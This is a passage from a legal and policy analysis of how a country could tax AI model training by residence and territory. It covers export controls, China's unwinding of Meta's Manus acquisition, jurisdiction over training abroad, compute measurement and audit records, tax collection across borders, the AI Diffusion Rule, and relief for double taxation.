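Advanced AI chips are subject to export controls, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the developer still owns them. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Supreme Court's ruling that this act does not authorize tariffs would not help D much, because the act was written to authorize blocking transactions.

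D could not leave in secret, since a move would involve hundreds or thousands of people and very large payments. Banks, cloud companies and shipping companies that helped D break the rules could face penalties too. If D abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, it would lose its models, much of its computing and many of its investors. The US government could also press foreign chipmakers to stop supplying D, because they rely on American equipment and software. If all this is right, developers can't credibly threaten to leave in order to defeat a tax.

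The argument is persuasive about a developer that wants to escape American power altogether. But a developer that only wants to escape a residence-based tax can become foreign and keep renting the same American data centers. The government would still have leverage over that developer through the data centers, though the developer might not care.

Export controls may also matter less over time. Developers replace their chips every few years, so where D installs its next chips matters more than where its current ones are. The government has allowed some chip sales to China and large data centers in the Gulf, which suggests that it is not always strict about exports. But it may be stricter with a departing developer, because chip sales earn money for American companies, while the developer would take its profits with it. Losing a leading developer would also alarm both political parties, much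 as a move to Canada by the defense contractor Lockheed Martin would.

Companies in allied countries already recruit from American laboratories. Mistral has hired their former staff and bought American chips without objection from Washington. If hundreds of researchers left at once, their departure would get more attention, and they would still lack their old employer's models and money. They would also have few places to go, because most countries with enough capital and electricity depend on the United States, China or the EU.

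The emergency powers also have legal limits. The act does not let a president restrict the export of "informational materials" unless certain other laws control them. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok partly on this ground. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials, although the government could respond by placing them under export controls. The Biden administration issued such a rule for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule.

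The president could still block a merger that would make D foreign. But that would be a political decision about one deal, and a president who disliked the training tax might allow the merger. Congress would be unwise to rely on emergency powers instead of writing rules into the tax.

### Manus: China's attempt to keep an AI company

The Chinese start-up Manus is the closest real test of whether a state can keep an AI company that has already moved. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding. According to Fortune (2026), it launched its product in March 2025 and announced that July that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore. In December, Meta said it was buying Manus and would close the start-up's Chinese operations. The price was about $2 billion.

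China did not stop the move to Singapore, but it acted against the sale. In January 2026, its commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal broke rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or exports. Quartz (2026) reports that officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On April 27, China's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw from it, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

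The sale had closed four months earlier. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says China had never before unwound a completed deal under its 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investment. Export controls could have restricted the technology, but they gave the government no power to reverse a change of ownership.

The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than any particular company, which O'Melveny reads as a sign that China was looking past legal form. The planning agency gave no reasons for the order. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* describes China's claim of jurisdiction as resting on Manus's remaining ties to the country, such as its founders and the origins of its technology.

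Meta complied, and Tencent and other original investors bought Manus back, as Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. By then it was mainly Chinese-owned and its founders could travel again, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The company was also hiring in Beijing.

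China therefore reversed the foreign takeover but only part of the move. Manus still had its overseas headquarters and more than 100 staff in Singapore in December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). If China had a residence-based training tax, then to tax the Singapore company it would still have to show that senior people managed it from China, or attribute its training to Chinese owners.

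The United States could copy only part of this approach. It can review foreign takeovers, and it has at least as much financial leverage over a foreign buyer as China had over Meta. But much of China's leverage over Manus came from preventing the founders from leaving the country, and an American court would be very unlikely to allow that to protect a merger review or a tax. Manus was also a small company that mostly built on other developers' models. If a government waited until a frontier developer had moved and found a foreign owner, it would have far more to unwind.

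## How far can a state enforce a tax on training done abroad?

A state can lawfully tax its own companies on training they do anywhere in the world, but it will have more trouble finding out how much they did, and even more trouble collecting from a company that has left. Country A could have the right to tax D's training in Norway without knowing how much took place. Even if A knew the exact amount, it might have no way to make a parent that has left pay the tax. A residence base works best while the parent stays, because A can then demand both the records and the money.

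### The right to tax conduct abroad

Lawyers call the right to make rules *jurisdiction to prescribe*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a state may make rules for conduct on its territory, for its nationals' activities abroad, and for foreign conduct with substantial effects at home. The first ground supports a tax based on data center location, and the second supports one based on corporate residence. The third might even justify an American tax on Alibaba's training in China, since a dangerous model could do harm in the United States. But every country could make the same claim about every developer, and a developer might then owe tax to all of them on a single training run.

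The leading American case on taxation by nationality is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cook v. Tait* (1924). An American citizen living permanently in Mexico City earned income from property there. He paid part of his American income tax under protest and sued to get it back, arguing that Congress couldn't tax him when both he and his property were outside the country. The Court ruled against him, holding that the power to tax him rested on his U.S. citizenship, wherever he lived and wherever his property was.

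That tax was on income, but the opinion relies on an earlier case about a tax that more closely resembles a training tax. In 1909 Congress began charging American citizens $7 per gross ton each year for using foreign-built yachts. In *United States v. Bennett* (1914), the Court upheld the charge on a yacht that an American had owned and used outside the United States for the whole tax period. A tax on D's use of chips in Norway would likewise tax a national for using a machine abroad. Both cases involved individuals, but Congress has taxed American companies on their worldwide income since 1909.

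A company has no birthplace or passport, so the law needs another test for its nationality. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto, with subsidiaries that supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and a new Spanish company ended up with the business. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who by its account owned 88% of the company. The International Court applied the traditional rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. Barcelona Traction was therefore Canadian, and the court dismissed Belgium's claim because only Canada could bring it.

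Under that rule, D is American and its Norwegian subsidiary is Norwegian, even though D owns every share. If country A is the United States, it would struggle to use nationality to justify taxing the subsidiary itself. Attribution avoids this problem because D then owes the tax.

An anti-inversion rule is harder to justify, because it treats a Bermuda company as American. *Barcelona Traction* is weaker authority against such a rule than it may look. The case concerned only which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, and the International Court of Justice acknowledged that some states also consider where a company is managed or who owns it. The court also accepted that national law may disregard a company's separate existence to stop people from evading legal obligations. A Bermuda parent with D's old managers and shareholders would be a good candidate for that treatment.

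Governments have since become more willing to look beyond where a company is incorporated. In *Corporate National Identity*, Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak argue that a company's nationality can no longer be treated as a fixed attribute that depends only on incorporation, headquarters or share ownership. This gives a taxing state more room to claim a company that has left, but other states can claim the company in the same way.

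### Why the statute needs clear wording

Even when Congress has the power to tax conduct abroad, American courts presume that it has not used that power unless the law clearly indicates otherwise. In 2015 a court relied on this presumption to limit an excise tax on insurance. Validus, a Bermuda company, sold reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and bought cover for its own risks from other foreign companies. The IRS charged Validus a 1% excise tax on the premiums for that second layer of cover, and Validus sued for a refund.

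The government argued that Congress wanted to put foreign insurers, which don't pay American income tax, on an equal footing with domestic ones, according to Justia's *Validus Reinsurance v. United States* (2015). Judge Rogers (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, found the statute ambiguous and ruled for Validus. The court distinguished contracts between an American and a foreign company, which the tax clearly covered, from contracts between two foreign companies, as the Society of Actuaries (2015) explains. To tax contracts between two foreign companies, the court required an "affirmative intention" from Congress, a phrase that *Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* (2015) quotes from the opinion. The IRS agreed to follow the decision, according to Alston & Bird's *Extraterritorial Taxation* (2016).

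A training tax could fail in the same way. If D's Norwegian subsidiary rents chips from a Norwegian cloud company, both parties to the contract are foreign, and a tax on "the training of AI models" might not cover the deal. Congress would need to specify that the tax applies wherever the computers are, covers training by foreign companies whose activity the law attributes to an American one, and applies even if the supplier is foreign.

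The 1909 yacht tax had a similar gap. In a companion case to *Bennett*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the tax to an American who lived permanently abroad, because the statute didn't clearly include such people. In *Cook*, the Court explained that it had based the earlier ruling on the statute's wording and had never doubted the power to tax him, so clearer wording would have been enough.

### Getting the records

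A tax office would need several kinds of records, because none of them is sufficient alone.

| Record | Who has it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Developer, chip seller, data center operator | The most computing that could have taken place | What the chips did |
| Cloud invoices | Developer, cloud company | Spending and hours of rented computing | Whether the customer was training a model or serving users |
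| Job logs | Developer, sometimes the cloud company | Which run used which chips, and for how long | Any runs missing from the logs |
| Model size and amount of training data | Developer | The operations in the final run | Experiments and failed runs |
| Approvals, messages and account permissions | Developer | Who chose, started and stopped the run | Informal understandings |

American tax law already requires Americans who control a foreign company to file Form 5471 each year, with the company's accounts and its dealings with related companies. The form would show that D's Norwegian subsidiary spent $2.5 billion, but not how much of that was for training. The standard penalty for not filing is $10,000 per company per year, plus up to $50,000 if the failure continues after a warning. D would owe $250 million in training tax on the subsidiary, so the maximum penalty of $60,000 is about 0.02%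 of what it might save by hiding the training.

Two other consequences of not filing matter more to a large company. It can lose part of its credit for foreign taxes, and the usual three-year limit on reopening its tax return doesn't start until it files the form.

A training tax could go further by treating all of a developer's spending as training unless its records show otherwise. Suppose the Norwegian subsidiary also spent $1.5 billion on inference, bringing its total to $4 billion. D would owe $400 million without logs and $250 million with them, so it would have a $150 million incentive to keep good logs.

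If D files but the IRS doubts the figures, the IRS can summon records that D controls, including those of its subsidiaries. If D doesn't produce foreign documents after a formal request, a court can stop it from relying on them later. Foreign secrecy law is only a partial defense. In the early 1980s an American grand jury wanted records from the Bank of Nova Scotia's branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, where bank secrecy laws applied. The bank delayed, and American courts fined it $25,000 a day, about $1.8 million in total. The courts could do this because the bank had an office in Miami.

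Some countries have *blocking laws*, which forbid companies to give certain information to foreign authorities. In a 1987 case involving the aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure despite a French blocking law, although they should consider France's interests. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and a company that breaks it could face penalties there. The simplest precaution is to require D to keep a copy of all its training records in country A from the start, because a foreign government is much less able to block the release of records kept there.

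A state could also request information through its tax treaties. Most follow the OECD's model, under which a country must get information for a treaty partner even if it doesn't need that information for its own taxes, and can't cite bank secrecy as a reason to refuse. The model's provision covers taxes of every kind, so it could include a training tax. But it also lets a country refuse to hand over trade secrets, and a developer would certainly say that its training logs contain many. Norway would also have little to share if its law didn't require anyone to keep such logs.

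### Cloud companies as witnesses

Records from someone other than the developer would make false reports riskier, as with the purchaser reports in S. 4825. For training, those records would come from data center operators, many of which are American even when the data center is abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects that reportedly involved AI.

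Richardson and colleagues describe operators as a legal "hook" into foreign data centers. Building on work by Lennart Heim and others, they suggest operators could keep records, check what AI companies report, and enforce rules. If D's Norwegian subsidiary rented its chips from Microsoft in Norway, the United States could require Microsoft to report the rental, and would not need D's cooperation or, in most cases, Norway's.

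These figures are rough. The team stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent boom, and used investment as a stand-in for computing power. It could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value, so the American share could be well above 48%. That share could also fall over time, because developers that want to avoid reporting could choose foreign operators. The researchers also caution that a legal claim over a data center doesn't guarantee control of it, which depends on the company's cooperation and the government's power to enforce the claim.

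An operator also can't always tell what its customer is doing. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and traffic between chips. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with users' demand. But a developer could break up its training so that it looks more like inference, and privacy measures stop many operators from looking inside a customer's jobs.

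### How accurately anyone can measure training

To tax spending, a state mostly needs honest accounts, but to tax computing operations it must estimate training compute, and the error depends heavily on how much the developer discloses. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, allows for an error of about a factor of three even in its most confident category. If a developer challenged a tax bill that could be three times too high, a court would overturn it.

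Chip counts are more reliable but give only an upper limit on training compute. A data center with 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second could do at most about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Real training usually achieves perhaps 30–50% of that speed, and the chips might spend anywhere from 20% to 80% of their time on training. The actual training total could therefore be anywhere from 1.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, a nearly sevenfold range. Most of that uncertainty is about how much time the chips spent on training, so counting them more carefully would not help much.

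The error is much smaller when the developer discloses how many chip-hours a training run took. Meta published unusually full figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision Meta used. At full speed, that would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who assumed 40% of full speed would estimate 4.4 × 10²⁵, about 16% more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ Meta reported.

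An auditor could also check the compute figure against the model's size and training data. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of those two numbers, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's figure. If this estimate were very different from one based on the developer's chip-hours, the auditor would have reason to investigate.

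Existing regulation allows errors of this size. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers of general-purpose AI models estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold, but a 30% error on a $250 million tax bill is $75 million.

These methods also work best on a finished model's main training run, which may be a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of released models. A tax on all of D's training would therefore have to rely on job logs, and D would have a reason to leave some jobs out.

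Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to test the logs. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give an inspector a record of the run, and the inspector would rerun short parts of the training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. This could show that a run took place as the developer described. To find undeclared runs, though, inspectors would have to examine a sample of all the relevant chips, so they would need to know where the chips are and have access to them. A state can't send inspectors into another country without permission, so American officials could check a Norwegian data center only if Norway agreed.

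For now, a tax on spending seems easier to enforce abroad than a tax on computing operations. Auditors already know how to compare invoices with bank payments, and the seller may report a different amount than the developer does. Compute estimates would still help auditors spot a developer whose reported spending looks too small for the models it releases.

### Collecting the money

The IRS can easily collect the tax from D while D is an American company with property in the United States. It can place a claim on D's property and, after giving notice, take money from D's bank accounts without suing first. It can also order D's customers to pay the IRS what they owe D. Since D is the taxpayer, the IRS doesn't need Norway's help to do this, even if all the training took place there.

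If D's parent is a Bermuda company with its property abroad, the IRS runs into the *revenue rule*, a very old rule under which courts in Britain, the United States and many other countries refuse to enforce foreign tax claims. In *Government of India v. Taylor* (1955), a British company had run an electricity business in Delhi, sold it to the Indian government, and moved the money to Britain before closing down. India claimed tax on the gain, but the House of Lords refused to let it collect from the money in Britain, even though the business, the sale and the buyer had all been in India.

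American courts apply the rule against other countries too. Canada sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in the United States over a smuggling scheme that had cost it tax revenue, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001. Judges generally refuse such claims because a government's power to collect tax stops at its border, and because they don't want to pass judgment on other countries' tax policies. A foreign judge might be especially wary of a tax on AI training, which is new and would affect an industry that many governments want to attract.

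The rule has exceptions, mostly for cases that involve tax without being claims for it:

- Courts may help gather evidence. In 1989 the House of Lords let Norway question witnesses in England for a Norwegian tax case.
- A government may prosecute tax fraud against another country under its own criminal law. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld American fraud convictions for smuggling liquor into Canada without paying Canadian tax.
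- A tax authority may recover money that someone took from it by fraud. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court let Denmark's tax authority pursue refunds that it said people had obtained by deception.

None of these would help much against a company that openly disputed its bill and refused to pay.

Treaties and EU law can override the rule. A 2010 EU directive requires member states to collect each other's taxes of any kind. Even if France couldn't stop Mistral from moving to Dublin, it could ask Ireland to collect any French training tax the company owed before leaving, as if it were an Irish tax.

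The United States can get much less help, because only a few countries, including Canada, France, the Netherlands and Japan, have a general agreement with it to assist with collection. It also opted out of the collection part of a multilateral tax convention that many countries have joined. Where a treaty applies, it can work well. Donald Dewees, an American living in Canada, owed $120,000 in penalties for failing to file Form 5471 for his small Canadian company over 12 years. Canada withheld his tax refund at the IRS's request, and he paid.

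But the Canadian treaty would not help the United States collect from a departed parent. It excludes claims against a company for years in which the company was a company under the law of the country asked to collect. Canada would therefore not collect American training tax from D's new parent if that parent were Canadian. Bermuda has no general collection agreement with the United States.

### What leverage remains after a company leaves

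A state can still collect tax from whatever a departed company keeps within its borders. If D inverts, the Bermuda parent's most valuable asset may be D itself, and the IRS could seize the parent's shares in D to satisfy a tax debt. It could also intercept payments to the parent from American customers. This assumes that the parent owes the tax, either because the debt predates its departure or because an anti-inversion rule still treats it as American.

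How much a state can collect this way depends on what the company would lose by leaving the country's market. Suppose the Bermuda parent owes $1 billion a year and has sold its American assets. It takes in $5 billion a year from American customers and spends $3 billion serving them. Leaving would lose it $2 billion a year, so it would rather pay the tax. In a smaller country where it made only $300 million a year after the cost of serving customers, it would leave rather than pay $1 billion. Its training costs don't affect this comparison, because it would bear them whether it stayed or left. So even a developer that is losing money overall could have reason to pay to stay in a large market.

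The United States therefore has far more leverage than most countries. But leverage through customers doesn't work against a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download for free. The developer may have no local sales revenue to intercept, and the state can't keep the model out by blocking payments.

A state is better off settling a company's tax debts before the company leaves. Britain requires a company to notify HMRC before it stops being a UK resident and to agree on how it will pay the tax it owes. If it doesn't, HMRC can pursue other companies in the group and directors who control the company. For a training tax, the same rule could require a deposit to cover the tax on any training that auditors haven't yet checked.

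Records also get harder to obtain after a company leaves, but the United States has a useful rule. An American company with a large foreign owner must report its dealings with related foreign parties and have their authorization to accept a summons for their records. Without that authorization, the IRS can decide how much the American company may deduct for payments to them. Congress could apply the same approach to training by letting the IRS estimate the Bermuda parent's training and bill D if the parent refused to provide its logs.

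### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls give the United States leverage that tax law lacks. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Under the archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a buyer's treatment depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer or its "ultimate parent" was headquartered.

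The rule gave the best treatment to companies from the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Norway. A company in London with an Emirati parent would not have qualified as British, and Alibaba's incorporation in the Cayman Islands would not have helped it. The test thus resembled the group-wide version of a residence base, except that it used headquarters instead of incorporation.

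Large companies from the favored countries could apply for a trusted status that let them build data centers abroad without a separate license for each shipment. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as a reward for meeting high security standards. In return, the companies had to limit where they put their chips. Suppose D's group owned one million identical chips:

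| Limit on the group's AI computing power | Effect on D |
|---|---|
| At least 50% in the United States, for American companies | At least 500,000 chips at home |
| At most 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies | At most 250,000 chips in all such countries together |
| At most 7% in any one of those other countries | At most 70,000 chips in, for example, the Emirates |

The limits applied to the combined chips of a company and all its parents and subsidiaries, so D could not have avoided them by setting up another subsidiary. The rule also required a trusted company to get permission before training the most advanced closed models outside the favored countries, or renting out computing for such training to companies from outside those countries.

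To check compliance, the government would have required each group to report twice a year how many chips it had at each facility. Companies would have had to keep records for five years and let officials audit their records and sites. Those with a more limited status, which covered one country at a time, would also have had to list their customers and show that they could verify that chips hadn't moved, for instance by measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby servers. A company that refused to cooperate could have lost its status and its easy access to chips. A training tax would need much the same reports, plus a record of what the chips were used for.

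On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. As a result, there is no evidence of how accurately companies would have reported their chips, or whether any would have moved their headquarters to get better treatment. The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries that it put in a second tier. Rhodium Group had already criticized the rule in *Silent Saboteurs* for dividing the EU's single market, since only some member states were on the favored list, and for setting limits that in some cases defied market logic.

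The formal rescission took another 18 months. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the ultimate-parent test, which had applied to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes since November 2023, remained in force. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a Chinese group's subsidiary still needed a license even if it was outside China.

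The November rule extends the test from companies that buy chips to companies that rent them. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide significant computing to companies whose ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for significant computing is equivalent to about 760 of the advanced chips the White House used as an example in 2025. Morrison Foerster reports that data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The Treasury Department, which also oversees the IRS, helped write the rule, according to BIS (2026).

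To comply, data center operators will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A separate rule in the Federal Register (2026) already requires some chip exporters to list remote users by the location of their ultimate parent. A training tax could use the same information to decide which corporate group each piece of training belongs to.

Congress could also make reports on training a condition of receiving chips, which would help the IRS learn about data centers it can't enter. Requiring companies to pay the tax before they receive chips would be riskier, because a court might treat that as a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. Few other governments could impose either condition. France, for example, can order Mistral to hand over its records, but it can't cut off the supply of Nvidia chips to a developer that has moved to Bermuda.

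## Should a state tax by residence and by territory at once?

A country with both large developers and large data centers, such as the United States, would probably do better to tax by both residence and territory than by either alone. A tax based only on residence misses foreign developers, even when they train in the same building as taxed ones. It also lets a company that moves its residence abroad keep using its American computers tax-free. Adding a tax on all training inside the country closes both gaps. The combined system still misses foreign developers that train abroad, and two countries may tax the same training run.

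### The developers that a residence base misses

Suppose country A taxes D's training at 10%, and D responds by giving up $1 billion of rented computing in A. The owner then rents the same machines to a foreign developer, which owes nothing. The amount of training in A stays the same, but A loses $0.1 billion in tax, although no company or chip has moved. With a budget of $10 billion, the foreign developer can also buy $10 billion of training, while D can buy only about $9.1 billion after paying the tax.

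How much this matters depends on how good the foreign developers are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. American laboratories may be further ahead with models they have not released.

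Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, using some tests it keeps private. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months.

The gap may be wider in the abilities that most worry governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best models succeeded in about 20. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. A less capable model can therefore be more dangerous than a better one whose developer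 restricts its use.

Customers also have more foreign models to choose from. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the United States has three leading developers and China has dozens of strong ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, both Chinese models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

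The tax alone might not drive many customers to these rivals. If D had $25 billion in yearly sales and passed on the whole $1 billion tax, its prices would rise by 4%. Existing price differences are much larger. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost from 53% less to 41% more than a comparable American model, depending on the task. Having less to spend on its next model would harm D more than losing customers.

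Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the newest model from Mistral, a European developer, is the best from outside the United States and China but scores below several Chinese models. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers, so an American tax based on corporate residence or data center location would not have covered it.

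Many Chinese developers, by contrast, train abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent paying $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips in Japan. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes training abroad and serving users from China as a common compromise, and cites a White House official's statement that Moonshot trained on a cluster in Thailand.

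Less is known about Chinese companies training AI in the United States. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle there. Tan thinks such rentals probably continue, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because the American government can watch them more easily in the United States. So a US territorial charge might raise little from Chinese developers at first.

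That could change as export controls tighten. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent American computers instead. In November, before the new rule on remote access took effect, these companies were already trying to secure more Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared new limits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

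### Adding a territorial charge

A combined base covers all training in A, whoever does it, plus all training abroad by A's own developers:

Tax = t × (H + R + F)

A state that taxes by both residence and territory taxes what its resident developers spend on training at home and abroad, plus what foreign developers spend on training within its borders. Residents' home training falls under both bases, but the state taxes it only once. If developer D, a resident of state A, spends $6 billion a year on training at home and $4 billion abroad, and a foreign rival spends $3 billion in A, a 10% tax on the combined base would raise $1.3 billion a year. The same rate would raise $1 billion on a residence base and $0.9 billion on a territorial one.

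The main benefit is that D gains less by changing its legal residence. If it becomes a foreign company and keeps training in A, it still owes $0.6 billion.

| What D does | Yearly tax, residence base | Yearly tax, combined base | Extra yearly computing cost | D's net gain, combined base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | $1 billion | $1 billion | None | None |
| Moves only its home training | $1.024 billion | $1.024 billion | $0.24 billion | Loses $0.264 billion |
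| Moves only its legal residence | None | $0.6 billion | None | $0.4 billion |
| Moves both | None | None | $0.24 billion | $0.76 billion |

D regains the full $1 billion tax saving if it also moves its computers, but it then pays more for computing. If foreign computing costs 4% more, the combined base reduces D's best net gain only from $1 billion to $0.76 billion a year. If it costs at least 10% more, D leaves its home training where it is and gains only $0.4 billion.

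This can still decide whether D leaves. If leaving costs $5 billion, the tax has to last about twelve years for the move to pay, compared with about eight under a residence base. If D can't move its computers cheaply, leaving never pays, because saving $0.4 billion a year forever is worth only $4 billion. D would also owe tax in A until it had found or built replacement data centers abroad.

Under the territorial charge, the foreign rival could save $0.3 billion in tax by moving its $3 billion of training out of A, at a cost of $0.12 billion a year. A would then lose both the tax and a customer for its data centers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on data centers push computing toward places with lower taxes unless governments coordinate.

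A could reduce this problem by charging foreign developers less. At 3%, the rival would stay and pay $90 million. If D became foreign, it would also keep its computers in A and pay $180 million, instead of moving them and paying nothing. But the lower rate would increase D's savings from becoming foreign from $0.76 billion to $0.82 billion, and voters might object to it.

Even a combined base misses Moonshot's training in Thailand. A tax on use could cover its paying customers in A. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens where the customer is, because companies can run their models in low-tax countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a tax of this kind in Britain. Revenue stayed at about 3.7% of national output even when the share of computing done in the country fell from 100% to 20%, which follows almost directly from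 taxing British use. As Faivre and Cen point out, a tax on use misses the training itself. It also misses any use of freely downloaded weights.

### When two countries tax the same training

Suppose D does its $4 billion of foreign training in country B, which taxes all training on its soil at 5%. D owes B $0.2 billion. A also taxes that training because D is resident there, so without relief D pays $1.2 billion in all. A has three usual ways to reduce the overlap:

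- A *credit* subtracts B's tax from A's tax.
- A *deduction* subtracts B's tax from the spending that A taxes.
- An *exemption* leaves out training that B has taxed.

| Relief that A gives | A collects | B collects | D pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Deduction | $0.98 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Credit | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
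| Exemption | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

A credit suits a corrective tax best because D pays 10% on every training run, wherever it happens. A deduction raises more revenue for A but makes D pay 14.5% on training in B, even though the risk is the same as at home. An exemption lets D pay only 5% on training in B, which brings back most of the leakage the residence base was meant to prevent.

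B's gain from a tax also depends on which method A uses. Under a credit, B could raise its rate to 10% and collect $400 million without costing D anything, because A would give up the same amount. Under a deduction, D would bear nearly all of B's tax and might move its training elsewhere, so B would hesitate to charge one. An exemption could lead host countries to compete by offering lower rates. If B charged 1%, D would pay $40 million on its training there instead of the $400 million that A would otherwise collect, and B could advertise that saving.

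A would lose revenue by giving a credit, but it might benefit more from B's tax also falling on Chinese developers that train in B, whom A cannot tax. Those developers would get no credit at home, so B would have to worry about losing their business and might try to tax only companies from countries that give credits. American income tax law already refuses to credit foreign taxes of that kind, and A could do the same.

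The credit needs a limit, or A would pay for B's high rates. If B charged 15%, A should credit only the first 10%. A should also apply the limit to each country separately. Suppose D spends $2 billion in a country that charges 15% and $2 billion in one that charges nothing. With separate limits, D owes A $0.2 billion on its untaxed foreign training. With one limit for all foreign training, D could use the extra credit from the first country and owe A only $0.1 billion.

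D would probably need a new credit written for this tax, since the existing American credit is for foreign income taxes and close substitutes. If D trained through its Norwegian subsidiary, A would have to attribute both the subsidiary's training and its tax payments to D. A should not credit a charge for a different harm, such as a local tax on electricity.

### Why existing treaties may not help

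Tax treaties normally settle which country may tax a company's income and require relief when two countries tax the same income. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that they generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment", or physical presence, in that country. A foreign developer that only rents computers from a cloud company in Iowa may not have a permanent establishment in the United States.

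A training tax would probably fall outside these limits, because it is not a tax on income or capital and a developer can owe it while losing money. A could then tax the foreign developer in Iowa without showing that it had a permanent establishment. But D would have no treaty right to a credit for B's tax and no right to ask the two governments to settle a dispute over it. A would have to write the credit into its own law or negotiate new agreements.

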